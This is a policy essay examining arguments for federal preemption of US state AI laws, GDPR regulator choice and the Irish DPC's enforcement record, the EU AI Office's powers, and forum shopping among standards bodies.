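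It is too early to draw strong conclusions from this. A Republican president can veto a strict federal law until January 2029, so industry can keep asking Congress for a national rule with little risk of getting one it would hate. Leading the Future's plan to keep fighting in 2028 is consistent with expecting a more favorable Congress later, but losing campaigns usually promise to return whatever they expect.

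EPIC's position has changed least, partly because it has always depended on the content of the law. Alan Butler, its director, told the same panel that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them nationally. Courts would then deal with direct conflicts between state and federal requirements. EPIC took a similar position on privacy in 2022, when it accepted preemption in exchange for strong rules.

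The FRONTIER Act lapses in January with the current Congress, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Axios predicted in June that a Democratic House would probably use the party's own AI framework instead of Trahan's bipartisan bill. Scott Wiener, who sponsored SB 53 as a state senator, will join the new Congress after winning a San Francisco seat with Public First's support. If a federal ceiling comes up for a vote, he will have to decide whether to support overriding SB 53.

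## The argument for a single national AI rule, premise by premise

Many of the companies that want a single national AI rule expect to gain from it, but their argument could still be right. It depends on six premises:

1. Differing state rules cost more than one rule would.
2. Companies can't avoid that cost by following the strictest state everywhere.
3. The effects of AI models cross state lines.
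4. One large state should not set policy for the whole country.
5. Congress will supply an adequate rule.
6. Uniformity requires a ceiling.

Some of these premises are much more convincing for rules on building frontier models than for rules on uses such as hiring, and at least one is less convincing for frontier models.

### How many state rules there are

The number of state AI bills, which supporters of a national rule often cite, is a poor measure of what companies have to do. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) counted 1,136 bills by late November 2025, of which states had enacted 136. (Totals published later are slightly higher.) Of the new laws, 65 dealt with deepfakes, 19 covered only the government's own use of AI, and 26 imposed no duties on anyone. The other 26, about one for every 44 bills introduced, put specific duties on private companies that develop or use AI. Fifteen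 of those are narrow rules for companies that use AI in a particular field, such as health insurance or food delivery. Only five are broad, and three of them are Californian.

Other counts are similarly low. Hayden's *Patchwork or Consensus* (2026) found that 33 of 276 state AI laws enacted from 2023 to 2025 regulated developers or companies using AI, and the 33 came from 12 states. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* lists 27 laws in 14 states for the same years. Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counted 29 states that had passed AI laws in 2026 by July 1, down from 39 by the same date in 2025.

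Hayden, who writes for the conservative Institute for Family Studies, goes a little too far in concluding that the states are converging on a consensus. Two states can share a concern about chatbots and still demand different warnings, tests and reports. One broad law can also affect more companies than twenty narrow ones, and companies have to prepare for bills that might pass. So the low counts refute the claim that companies face 1,000 different rules, but they don't show that the existing rules are cheap to follow.

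### What differing rules cost

For privacy law, at least, Castro, Dascoli and Diebold (2022) estimate in *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* that fifty state laws would cost out-of-state businesses $98 billion to $112 billion a year, or more than $1 trillion over ten years. They wrote the paper for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that wants Congress to override state privacy laws. TechNet, a technology trade group, helped pay for the work, though ITIF says it kept full editorial independence.

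They calculated the figure in five steps:

1. Count the privacy restrictions that each state passed from 2003 to 2021.
2. Add the restrictions of every other state, giving more weight to states with a larger share of the consumer products, consumer finance and advertising industries.
3. Multiply the total by how heavily each industry relies on data, using software spending per worker as a proxy.
4. Compare this score with industry earnings, controlling for the size of the state's economy, the year and the industry. Each extra point went with 0.39% lower earnings.
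5. Assume that all fifty states pass privacy laws over 15 years, with ten, four or two restrictions each, and apply the 0.39%.

The trillion-dollar estimate doesn't measure the cost of differences between state laws. The score counts restrictions, so fifty identical laws would produce the same estimate as fifty conflicting ones. The regression also combines in-state and out-of-state restrictions into one figure, so it doesn't test whether another state's rule costs a company anything extra. Most of the laws in the data only require companies to report data breaches, which makes them a weak basis for predicting the cost of broader privacy rights. The model doesn't control for lasting differences between states, and it leaves out benefits to consumers.

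Castro and colleagues estimate that California's privacy law costs businesses inside the state $46 billion a year, and they check this against a state-sanctioned estimate of $55 billion. But the state's study ignored effects on other states, so it can't be used to check their estimate of what a patchwork of state laws would cost.

The title of ITIF's press release, *50-State Patchwork of Privacy Laws Could Cost $1 Trillion More* (2022), presents the trillion dollars as the extra cost compared with a single federal law, but the report doesn't estimate what that federal law would cost. ITIF's earlier *Federal Data Privacy Law Mirroring Europe or California Would Cost US* (2019) put a strict national law at about $122 billion a year and a more limited one at about $6 billion. Choosing the limited law over the strict one would save about as much as eliminating every out-of-state cost, though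 the comparison is rough because the two studies used different methods. By ITIF's figures, a business should care at least as much about what the national rule requires as about having a single rule.

Differing rules almost certainly raise companies' costs, because lawyers have to compare definitions. Small companies can't spread that expense over many customers. A later ITIF report, *The State of Privacy* (Johnson, 2026), finds that state privacy laws differ meaningfully in how they define key terms and organise enforcement, although the vast majority share common provisions.

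The cost is probably small so far for frontier models, because the three state laws overlap and their main duties apply to very large developers. An employer that uses a hiring tool in twenty states has a stronger complaint, but it already has to follow twenty sets of employment law.

The push for a national rule may itself be adding to the cost. Brennen, quoted by DC Journal, thinks "what really harms innovation is regulatory uncertainty, rather than more complicated compliance regimes". Every attempt at preemption makes it harder for companies to know which state laws will survive.

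### Whether companies can follow the strictest state

When state rules differ only in strictness, a company can follow the strictest one everywhere. A developer that reports every safety incident within New York's 72-hour deadline also meets California's original 15-day deadline.

This doesn't work when states demand incompatible things. If one state required employers to check a hiring tool's results by race and another barred them from collecting applicants' race, no single practice would satisfy both. Real laws are less contradictory. Illinois bars employers from using zip codes as a proxy for race in hiring analytics, while Texas's AI law provides that unequal outcomes alone don't prove intent to discriminate. An employer can satisfy both by following Illinois. Chatbot rules may come to conflict, since Brennen finds that Republican-backed bills are more likely to require strong age verification.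 To comply, a company may have to collect more data about children, which could break another state's privacy rules.

Companies can also tailor their products to each state. Illinois lets people sue over misuse of their biometric data, and Castro and colleagues report that Nest, which makes smart home devices, does not offer facial recognition there. This keeps the Illinois rule from affecting products in other states, but customers in Illinois lose the feature.

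Rules on testing frontier models are harder to confine to one state, so a developer can follow the strictest state's rule everywhere and would find it hard not to. Doing so removes the burden of handling differences between states, but the developer must still meet the strictest rule. In the earlier worked example, those differences accounted for 15 of the developer's burden of 75. A company that still objects once that 15 is gone is objecting to the rule itself.

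### Effects across state lines and competition with China

A model can help someone attack a power grid in any state, wherever the developer trained it. This spillover is the best reason for national rules on frontier models, since states acting alone may regulate too little. It supports a national minimum, but it is no reason to stop a state from setting stricter rules unless those rules harm other states.

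Hiring is different because the applicant, the employer and the job are usually in the same state, even if the software comes from California. That state has most of the information and bears most of the consequences.

The most serious argument that one state's strict rules harm other states concerns competition with China. The White House defends its framework partly by warning that a patchwork of state laws threatens innovation and national security. The strongest version of the argument is that the whole country loses if American developers fall behind, but a state legislature has little reason to consider losses outside its borders and no access to classified intelligence. Federal officials are better placed to decide how much delay is worth accepting for safety. They have already begun to do so. Brennen notes that the Trump administration, despite opposing state laws on frontier AI,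 has restricted or delayed the release of some leading models on national security grounds.

However, this is an argument against any rule that slows developers too much, including a federal one. It supports a *single* rule only if state laws cause significant delays that a national law would avoid. The current frontier laws mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, which probably takes little time for a company that spends billions of dollars on AI. A state law requiring six months of testing before release would be a much better example of such a delay. Anyone who relies on this argument should also accept a strict national rule if the officials responsible for national security ask for one.

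### One state's rules for everyone

If developers apply California's rules nationwide, people in Ohio live with the decisions of legislators they can't vote out. Castro and colleagues estimate that businesses outside California bear $32 billion of the $78 billion annual cost of the state's privacy law. Their estimate has all the problems described above, but the objection that people can't vote out the legislators doesn't depend on it.

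The Supreme Court considered a similar complaint in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). In 2018 about 63% of California's voters approved Proposition 12, which bans the sale of pork in the state unless farmers gave the breeding pigs a minimum amount of space. Californians import nearly all their pork, so farmers in other states have to make most of the changes. The producers lost by five votes to four. They had made two main arguments:

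- **A state may not pass a law that in practice controls business in other states.** All nine justices rejected this as a general rule. Many ordinary state laws affect how companies behave elsewhere.
- **The burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeded the benefits to California.** The justices split on this. Three in the majority thought judges had no way to weigh farmers' costs against voters' moral objections to cruelty. Four, including two of those three, thought the producers had not alleged a substantial enough burden. The four dissenters would have let the claim go forward.

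The decision makes most challenges to even-handed state AI laws difficult, but it doesn't rule them out. Six justices were willing to weigh a law's burdens against its benefits in some cases, and a court might find that easier for an AI law whose costs and benefits are both financial. A developer would need good evidence of the burden, and an estimate like ITIF's probably wouldn't be enough.

*Ross* is about what a state may do when Congress has not legislated. Congress could override Proposition 12, and the justices acknowledged that Congress has the power to regulate the pork trade. The case therefore leaves open whether one state *should* have so much influence.

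The best objection to the premise is that lax states also influence other states. If a developer in a state with no safety rules releases a model that causes harm in Ohio, Ohioans are affected by that state's decision. Someone who objects to California's influence on principle should object to this too, and would therefore want a national minimum. The problem hardly arises for hiring, because an employer can follow California's rules in California and Ohio's in Ohio.

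### Whether Congress will supply an adequate rule

Congress has a poor record here. Companies have asked for a national privacy law since at least 2018 and still don't have one. Jung (2026) argues in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that Congress is the right place to settle the matter, but calls it gridlocked and expects a patchwork. In its guide for companies, *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap-Up*, the law firm Epstein Becker Green also considers preemption unlikely in the near term.

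Londono (2026) is more hopeful in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. Members of the new Congress want strict AI rules, while the president prefers light ones and can veto a bill. Londono thinks this disagreement could lead to a moderate compromise, but it could just as easily lead to no law, since either side may prefer to wait for the next election.

Congress might also pass a law too weak to substitute for state law. Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell have proposed the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have a federal centre help agencies develop voluntary best practices. Jung thinks the Act would let federal agencies occupy the whole field and so displace state AI laws by implication. That seems unlikely, because courts are reluctant to find field preemption even when the federal rules are binding. If Jung is right, though, states would lose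 enforceable laws and get voluntary guidance instead.

Supporters of a national rule can avoid relying on a promise of a later rule by putting the rule and the override of state laws in the same bill, as the FRONTIER Act does. People then only have to judge that rule and decide whether they trust Congress to keep it current. The act leaves state hiring laws in place, so it provides no reason to displace them.

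### Whether uniformity requires a ceiling

Only a ceiling can make state rules completely uniform, but companies may not need that much uniformity. Nearly all states have adopted most of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales and other business dealings, without Congress requiring it. The Buckeye Institute's *A Federalism Opportunity in a Congressional Failure* (2023) proposed that states fix the privacy patchwork themselves. But any state can amend its law later, as has happened with the privacy laws modelled on Virginia's.

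A ceiling wouldn't make the law completely uniform either. The House draft of June 2026 left general state law in place, so juries in two states could still disagree about whether a developer was negligent. A broader ceiling would leave fewer differences between states but remove more protections. Jung quotes Anthropic as wanting preemption "construed narrowly, with ambiguity resolved in favor of preserving state authority".

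The need for uniformity doesn't determine how strict the ceiling should be. If Congress gets the rule wrong, a ceiling prevents states from trying something better.

### States as laboratories

The main argument for letting states regulate AI is that nobody knows yet which rules work. Justice Louis Brandeis made the classic case in a 1932 dissent, writing that a state could serve as a laboratory and "try novel social and economic experiments without risk to ...". Hung argues similarly against the 2025 moratorium.

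For a state's experiment to teach other states anything, several things must be true:

- States try different rules.
- The rules stay in force long enough to have an effect.
- The effects stay mostly within the state, so that other states can serve as a comparison.
- Somebody measures the results.
- Legislators elsewhere take notice of them.

State AI laws have mostly failed the second condition so far. Colorado's 2024 act was the boldest experiment, but it never took effect, so nobody found out whether it would have reduced discrimination. Jung reports that the state's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement in April 2026, on the day the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit. Cooley's *State AI Laws* (2026) reported that month that several California transparency laws had not been enforced. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois' audits begin in 2028, according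 to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*. If Congress overrides the Illinois law next year, the experiment will end before the first required audit.

If developers follow California's frontier law in every state, researchers have no states without it for comparison. The experiment also isn't "without risk to the rest of the country," as Brandeis put it, because both the model's risks and the rule's costs spread beyond the state. Researchers can still compare developers before and after the law, or check whether published safety plans and incident reports contain useful information.

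Chatbot laws are more promising. California and New York passed companion chatbot laws in 2025, and Brennen counts 14 more states that passed similar laws in the first half of 2026, six under Democratic control and eight under Republican. Some of these laws have stronger age checks than others, so a researcher could compare how well they protect children. But those 14 states copied the idea before anyone could have known whether the first two laws worked.

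Few people seem to be measuring results. MultiState, the Future of Privacy Forum and Brennen count and classify AI laws, which is useful but doesn't show what the laws achieve. ITIF's *State Privacy Laws Show the SECURE Data Act's Merits and Political Appeal*, like the Chamber of Commerce, treats the spread of similar state privacy laws as a sign of consensus, but that spread doesn't show that the laws protect anyone's privacy. The statistical study of the federal spam law showed that evaluation is possible, but when one state pays for an evaluation, most of the benefit goes to the other 49. Utah's legislators at least have to revisit the state's AI disclosure law, which expires in July 2027 unless they renew it.

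### Premises that don't depend on who wins

Harm from frontier models spreads across state lines, which is a reason for a national rule whoever controls Congress. Safety advocates should accept this reason even if they expect a weak rule, and developers should accept it even if they expect a strict one. But it justifies only a national minimum that states can exceed. The cost of complying with different state rules is a better argument for barring stricter state laws, and it also applies whoever wins, but for frontier models that cost is small as long as state laws stay similar. For hiring, the local effects and the chance to compare results between states favor leaving the rules to the states, including states whose rules one dislikes.

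Whether a person accepts the other premises depends much more on the result they expect. People who disagree about AI will disagree about whether Congress's rule is adequate, and complaints about California's influence come mostly from people who dislike its laws.

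## Choosing a regulator inside the European Union

American companies and their critics argue about which level of government should write the rules. In the EU, where a company is based can matter a great deal to it even when the rule is the same in every country, because one country's authority may enforce that rule on behalf of all the others. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has worked this way since May 2018.

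### How the one-stop shop works

Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a cross-border case goes through these steps, most of which the European Data Protection Board's *Binding decision 1/2021* (2021) sets out:

1. **Main establishment.** This is normally the company's central administration in the EU. If another EU office decides why and how the company uses personal data, and can carry those decisions out, that office counts instead.
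2. **Lead authority.** The data protection authority of that country investigates.
3. **Draft decision.** The lead authority sends a draft to the other authorities concerned, such as those in countries where many users live.
4. **Objections.** The others have four weeks to object, and must give relevant reasons.
5. **Binding decision.** If the lead authority rejects an objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, which brings together all the national authorities. The Board has a month, or two in complex cases, to decide by a two-thirds majority. After that a simple majority is enough.
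6. **Final decision.** The lead authority must follow the Board's ruling when it issues its own decision to the company.

The lead authority therefore controls when a case starts, how broad it is and how long it takes. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' report *5 years* (2023) says that other authorities can intervene only once there is a draft decision, but the GDPR also lets any authority take urgent measures in its own country for up to three months, as Norway did against Meta's targeted advertising in 2023.

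*Getting Critical* (2022), a study of the rules for cloud providers, explains that a company with no office in the EU gets no lead authority. Each national authority can then act against it separately. OpenAI was in this position when Italy's authority had ChatGPT suspended there in March 2023. In February 2024 OpenAI made its new Irish company responsible for European users' data, and Ireland's regulator became its lead authority.

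### Why so many companies are in Ireland

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead authority for Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft, TikTok and many smaller technology companies. Amazon's lead authority is in Luxembourg, and Netflix's and Uber's are in the Netherlands. The writer Cory Doctorow called such countries "crime havens" that compete to offer companies the most hospitable environment (quoted in the Irish Times, *Data Protection Commission defends record after crime haven broadside*, 2024).

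Most of the big companies had other reasons to choose Ireland. It taxed trading profits at 12.5%, its people speak English, and American companies had been hiring there for decades. Apple opened a factory in Cork in 1980, and Google and Facebook had set up in Dublin by 2008. The European Commission did not propose the one-stop shop until 2012, so these companies cannot have come for it. If they chose Ireland for its taxes, they weren't choosing a regulator by the results they expected from it, although the effect on enforcement is the same.

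The motives of companies that came to Ireland later are harder to judge, because they could see how the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) worked, but tax, language and a supply of experienced staff also attracted them. OpenAI's move to Ireland shows that it gained from dealing with a single lead authority instead of many authorities. But it could have had this by setting up in any EU country, so the move does not show that it preferred the DPC.

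A company can also change its regulator without moving its whole business. In January 2019 the French authority fined Google €50 million, after finding that Google's Irish office did not yet make the relevant decisions about data. Google had already arranged for its Irish company to take responsibility for European users' data that month, which made the Irish authority the lead regulator for later cases. TikTok did something similar in 2020, while the Dutch authority was investigating it. The Dutch authority fined TikTok €750,000 for a violation that had already ended and passed the rest of the case to the Irish authority.

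Low taxes don't always come with a mild regulator. Luxembourg's data protection authority fined Amazon €746 million in 2021, then the largest GDPR fine. The big companies also haven't left Ireland, even though its Data Protection Commission has imposed more than €4 billion in fines. Either the regulator was never their main reason for being there, or they don't expect to do better elsewhere.

### The WhatsApp fine

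The best-documented dispute over an Irish draft concerns WhatsApp, which belongs to Meta (then called Facebook). In December 2018 the DPC began examining whether WhatsApp told people clearly enough what it did with their data. On December 24, 2020, the DPC sent the other authorities a draft decision. In it, the DPC found that WhatsApp had given users only 59% of the required information and had given none to non-users, whose phone numbers it collected from users' contact lists. The DPC proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million.

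Eight authorities from seven countries objected. Germany's federal authority called the fine "hardly noticeable" for a group of Facebook's size and wanted one near the legal maximum of 4% of yearly revenue. Poland's authority thought the DPC had modelled the amount on the French fine against Google, which concerned different facts. The DPC replied that it had used the French case only as a check after calculating the fine. It also said the German authority was relying on a principle of German law that a fine should reflect how much the offender will feel it.

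Part of the dispute was about the GDPR's limit on fines for a company that breaks several provisions in linked operations. The total may not exceed "the amount specified for the gravest infringement". The DPC and WhatsApp took this to mean that only the worst infringement counts towards the fine. The Board held that the phrase refers to the legal maximum, because on the DPC's reading a company that broke four provisions would pay no more than one that broke only the worst of them.

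On July 28, 2021, the European Data Protection Board told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) to reassess and increase its proposed fine. The DPC's *Decision concerning WhatsApp Ireland Ltd* (2022) calls this a "clear instruction". The final fine was €225 million, at least four and a half times what the DPC had proposed. The case took 32 months. Other authorities had no draft to object to for the first 24 months, and the Board settled the dispute in less than two.

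WhatsApp then asked the EU's General Court to annul the Board's decision, but in 2022 that court said WhatsApp could challenge only the DPC's final decision, in a national court. In February 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P* (2026) reversed this, because the Board's ruling had left the DPC no discretion. The General Court must now decide whether WhatsApp broke the rules. The Board's power to overrule a lead authority has therefore also given companies another venue for challenging decisions.

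### How often the Board overruled Ireland

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) found that by May 2023 the European Data Protection Board had overruled 75% of the Irish Data Protection Commission's decisions in cross-border investigations, or six of eight. The Board had overruled only one other country's regulator, once. ICCL also gives a figure of 88% if it leaves out three decisions from January 2023, but 88% does not match any whole number of the remaining five.

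With so few cases, the direction of the changes matters more than the percentage, and according to ICCL, the Board insisted on tougher measures every time. A week after the report came out, the DPC announced a €1.2 billion fine on Meta for sending Europeans' data to the United States. ICCL's *Statement on remarks by Data Protection Commissioner on RTE Six One News* (2023) notes that the DPC had originally proposed no fine in that case.

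The comparison with other countries is less fair to Ireland, because authorities are much more likely to object to a draft about Meta, which has users in all their countries, than to one about a medium-sized Estonian company. France or Germany might also have lost some votes if they had handled Meta's cases. But that would not explain why the Board always wanted more from Ireland.

ICCL also criticised the DPC for settling 83% of cross-border complaints by "amicable resolution", in which the company satisfies the person who complained and no investigation follows. This is often the quickest way for someone to get their data deleted, but it does little for other users if the company keeps treating them the same way. ICCL argues that using it for repeat offenders breaches the Board's guidelines.

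In 2021 ICCL reported that 98% of the major cases referred to Ireland were unresolved. ITPro's *Irish data regulator fails to resolve 98% of big tech GDPR cases* notes the contrast with Spain, whose authority had produced 41 draft decisions with less money and fewer staff. Counting drafts favours an authority with simpler cases, but a lack of money does not fully excuse the DPC's record, since by 2022 its budget was among the five largest in the EU.

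### What the Irish regulator says

The DPC rejects most of this criticism. When a television interviewer put the 75% figure to the data protection commissioner in May 2023, she did not accept that other authorities had "overruled" her office and said of the figure, "I'm not sure it is even a statistic". But "overruled" seems accurate for a binding vote that led to a €1.2 billion fine where the DPC had proposed none. The DPC had a stronger case in 2024, when it answered Doctorow's claim that EU courts had overturned most of its rulings. The courts had overturned none of them, and the changes to its decisions had come from the Board.

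The DPC told an Irish parliamentary committee that there was "little to no basis in fact" for suggesting that some cases were moving slowly, according to the Irish Examiner's *Data protection watchdog in dispute with Dáil committee over 'inaccurate data'*. The WhatsApp timetable makes this hard to accept, though the DPC spent part of the two years giving the company several chances to respond, and a court might have thrown out a rushed decision.

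The Data Protection Commission's (DPC) best answer to its critics is its recent record. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts its fines since 2018 at €4.04 billion. In 2025 it fined TikTok €530 million for sending Europeans' data to China, and the other authorities agreed without a vote by the Board. That fine was almost half of the €1.15 billion total that MLex's *Watchdogs issued €1.15bn in fines in 2025* (2026) reports for all of Europe's data protection authorities that year.

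However, the €4.04 billion includes the €1.2 billion Meta fine that the DPC didn't want to impose, and at least €175 million that the Board's intervention added to WhatsApp's fine. These two amounts make up about a third of the total. The record is good evidence that the one-stop shop can produce large fines, but weaker evidence that Ireland would have imposed them by itself.

The DPC still has a backlog, with 53 cross-border inquiries open at the end of 2025, according to William Fry's *A Record Breaking Year*. It also still settles most complaints amicably, with 163 such resolutions in a year when it concluded 208 cross-border complaints.

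The Irish government chooses the DPC's commissioners, although their decisions affect people throughout the EU. In 2025 it appointed Niamh Sweeney, a former senior executive at Meta, and other EU countries had no say in the appointment. ICCL complained to the European Commission that the selection process did not protect the regulator's independence, and the Commission said it had no power to intervene, as RTÉ reported. Sweeney's former job doesn't show how she will decide cases.

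### Deadlines for the lead authority

The EU first chose to keep the one-stop shop and speed it up. A regulation adopted in November 2025 gives all national authorities the same criteria for accepting complaints and sets deadlines for each stage. It covers only cases that begin after April 2, 2027, as Matheson's *New era for cross-border GDPR enforcement* explains, so it won't help with the existing backlog.

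Under the regulation that EU governments and the European Parliament agreed on in June 2025, an investigation should normally take no more than 15 months, with up to 12 more for the most complex cases. The DPC's draft on WhatsApp took 24 months, so it would have met the longer deadline. The regulation may prevent the worst delays, but it doesn't change who the lead authority is. A draft can meet the deadline and still be too lenient, and it would still be up to the other authorities and the Board to address that.

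### Moving enforcement to the Commission

Later EU laws moved oversight of the largest companies from national authorities to the European Commission. The Digital Services Act of 2022 covers how online platforms deal with illegal content and other risks. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have extra duties, such as assessing the risks they create for children. Only the Commission enforces these duties, so a platform can't get a different regulator for them by moving to another EU country. The country of establishment still has the main responsibility for smaller platforms.

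Central enforcement hasn't been obviously faster. The Commission opened its investigation of the social network X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, €120 million, in December 2025. The DPC took just as long to produce its draft on WhatsApp, though the Commission was enforcing a new law and had to build up its staff.

The AI Act also gives the Commission exclusive powers over general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build products on. The Commission exercises these powers through its AI Office, so a developer answers to the same office for its models whether its European headquarters are in Dublin, Paris or Tallinn.

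The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, left those powers in place and extended the AI Office's control from models to many of the products built on them. The Office now has exclusive responsibility for two kinds of AI system:

- A system that runs on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. Including the whole group means that a developer can't get a national regulator by having one subsidiary build the model and another build the chatbot.
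- A system that forms part of a very large platform or search engine.

National authorities still supervise some systems of the first kind, including those used in critical infrastructure, the justice system and products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices. They also supervise companies that only use someone else's system. If a national authority suspects that a system the AI Office supervises breaks the law, it can ask the Office to act. The Office must answer within four months and give reasons if it refuses.

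The amendments also let the Office inspect a company's premises, accept binding commitments and impose fines. These powers have applied since August 2, 2026, so there is little record to judge them by. The same amendments postponed many of the rules the Office is meant to enforce on AI systems. The duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring won't apply until December 2027, partly because the harmonised standards were late.

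A developer with its headquarters in Dublin now deals with different enforcers for different parts of its business:

| What the case is about | Who enforces | What other national authorities can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal data used to train a model | The DPC, as lead authority | Object to its draft and outvote it on the Board |
| The safety of the model | The AI Office | Ask the Office to act |
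| A chatbot built on the developer's own model | The AI Office | Ask the Office to act and get an answer within four months |
| Another company's hiring tool built on the model | National authorities where the tool is sold or used | Act in their own countries |

The first row still matters a good deal for AI. In April 2025 the DPC opened an inquiry into X's use of Europeans' posts to train generative AI. The AI Act did not change who handles such cases, so a developer's choice of headquarters still affects which regulator decides what data it may use.

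### Whether the lobbying moved to Brussels

Central enforcement has mostly removed the gain from choosing one EU country over another, at least for the largest platforms and model developers, but firms can still gain by influencing the enforcer. In Ruta's model, centralization can make lobbies stronger or weaker, and there are reasons to expect either here.

Unlike the Commission, Ireland depends on a few American companies for much of its corporate tax revenue. But EU law requires data protection authorities to be independent of their governments, while the AI Office is part of the Commission, a political body that also proposes laws and negotiates trade deals. A company unhappy with how the Commission enforces a law can also ask it to propose changing that law.

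In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, called for a two-year pause in parts of the AI Act. In November the Commission proposed the amendments that postponed the high-risk rules. The Commission had its own reasons for the delay, since standards and many national authorities weren't ready, so the letter may not have made much difference. But the companies gained a delay in every EU country at once, which a friendly Irish regulator could not have given them.

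Foreign governments have more reason to press the Commission than to press a national privacy authority, because the Commission can weigh a fine against tariffs. In July 2026 the US administration criticised a fine the Commission had imposed on Google under another EU law, the Digital Markets Act (Agence Europe, *Europe Daily Bulletin No. 13916*, 2026). American objections have not stopped the Commission from fining Google and X. It is harder to know whether the objections have reduced or delayed fines, because outsiders rarely see what the Commission first intended.

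Outsiders could see what the DPC had proposed to fine WhatsApp, because the Board published the range, the objections and the reasons for raising the fine. Other authorities could also vote to overrule a lenient DPC draft, but they have no such vote over the AI Office. The Court of Justice can increase a fine that the Office imposes, but only if somebody brings the case to court, and a company has no reason to challenge its fine for being too low.

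## Choosing a standards body or private certifier

A company that wants to be overseen by Ireland's privacy regulator has to run part of its business from Ireland. Switching to a different standards body can be much easier, because many compete to endorse new technologies. Some are friendlier to companies than others, but choosing the friendliest can backfire if customers don't trust its approval.

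In *A Model of Forum Shopping*, Lerner and Tirole (2006) present this trade-off as a three-stage game. A sponsor, such as a company with a new technology, picks a certifier, such as a standards body. The certifier studies the proposal and decides whether to endorse it. Users then decide whether to adopt it.

### Why the friendliest certifier may be a bad choice

Users who adopt the proposal get a + b + c:

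- a is the appeal that everyone can see.
- b is hidden quality, which only the certifier learns.
- c is what the sponsor concedes to users, such as cheaper patent licences.

If users adopt, the sponsor earns π(c), which falls as it concedes more. The certifier cares about users but also gives the sponsor's profit a weight of α, so it endorses the proposal when a + b + c + απ(c) is at least zero. A friendlier certifier has a higher α and accepts a lower b. Users can't see b, but they know how friendly the certifier is. They adopt an endorsed proposal only if

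E[a + b | a + b + c + απ(c) ≥ 0] + c ≥ 0

The first term is the average of a + b across all the cases in which this certifier would endorse the proposal.

In the invented example below, b is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 10, and the sponsor earns 10 − c²/2 if users adopt.

| Proposal | Certifier's weight on sponsor's profit (α) | Concession (c) | Chance of endorsement | Average value to users if endorsed | Sponsor's expected profit |
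| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak, a = −8 | 0 | 2 | 20% | 2 | 1.6 |
| Weak, a = −8 | 0.5 | 2 | 40% | 0 | 3.2 |
| Weak, a = −8 | 1 | 2 | 60% | −2 | 0 |
| Attractive, a = −1.5 | 1 | 1 | 95% | 0 | 9.0 |

For the weak proposal, the certifier with a weight of 0.5 endorses whenever b is at least 2, so the average b among endorsed proposals is 6. Users then expect −8 + 6 + 2 = 0, which is just enough for them to adopt. The certifier with a weight of 1 endorses more often, whenever b is at least −2, so the average falls to 4. Users would then expect to lose 2, so they ignore the endorsement. The sponsor could get them to adopt by conceding about 3.1 instead of 2, but its expected profit would then be only 2.6.

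The sponsor of the attractive proposal can use the friendlier certifier because users need less persuading, and it concedes only half as much. The rows with profits of 3.2 and 9.0 show the highest profit each sponsor can earn with any certifier and any concession. The two cases illustrate Lerner and Tirole's general result that sponsors of more attractive proposals choose friendlier certifiers and make fewer concessions. A sponsor's choice of a friendly certifier therefore does not necessarily mean that its product is bad.

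Lerner and Tirole also find that regulation can't improve on private choices when a proposal is mildly attractive, and that partial regulation does harm when the proposal is attractive. These conclusions would be hard to apply to AI safety because, in the basic model, users understand the certifier's leanings and can refuse the product, and the product harms nobody else.

### A test on 59 standards bodies

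Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2005), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, compared the model with the rules of 59 standards bodies, mostly in electronics, telecommunications and information technology. They scored each body's friendliness to sponsors from zero to four, with one point each for being a special interest group, having only companies as members, deciding by simple majority, and being among the younger half of the sample. They measured concessions by whether sponsors had to license their patents free or on "reasonable" terms, and whether they had to accept the body's rulings in disputes.

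Friendlier bodies tended to demand fewer concessions, with a correlation of −0.53. Bodies that required free licences averaged 0.6 points for friendliness, while the others averaged 1.6.

The evidence that better proposals go to friendlier bodies is much weaker. Chiao and colleagues had no direct measure of a proposal's appeal, so they used the maturity of standards in its technical field instead. Bodies in mature fields averaged 1.7 points and the rest averaged 1.1, a difference just short of statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Their regression table also has a negative coefficient where they describe a positive relationship in the text, which may be a misprint.

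The study compares rulebooks and doesn't follow sponsors as they choose a body. Companies that own patents may found bodies with corporate membership and lenient licensing rules, which would produce the same correlation even if sponsors didn't shop among bodies. Chiao and colleagues say their main result is better read as correlation than causation if new bodies can't enter freely. The typical body in the sample had about 14 others in its technical field, and the link between friendliness and concessions was stronger in fields with more bodies.

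### One committee for Europe's AI standards

Under the AI Act, by contrast, the European Commission chose the standards bodies. The act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, to reduce risks to an "acceptable" level, but it doesn't say how much bias is acceptable. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, to fill in such details. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas for them to cover, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.

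The Commission left out ETSI, the third European standards body. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), the Commission reportedly thought American and Chinese companies had gained the upper hand there. If so, the Commission also chose its venue partly for the result it expected.

A company that dislikes the draft standards can't get the same legal benefit by taking its proposal to a rival European body, so it has a strong reason to influence JTC 21, the joint committee that writes them.

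Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 people on the committee:

| Group | People | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
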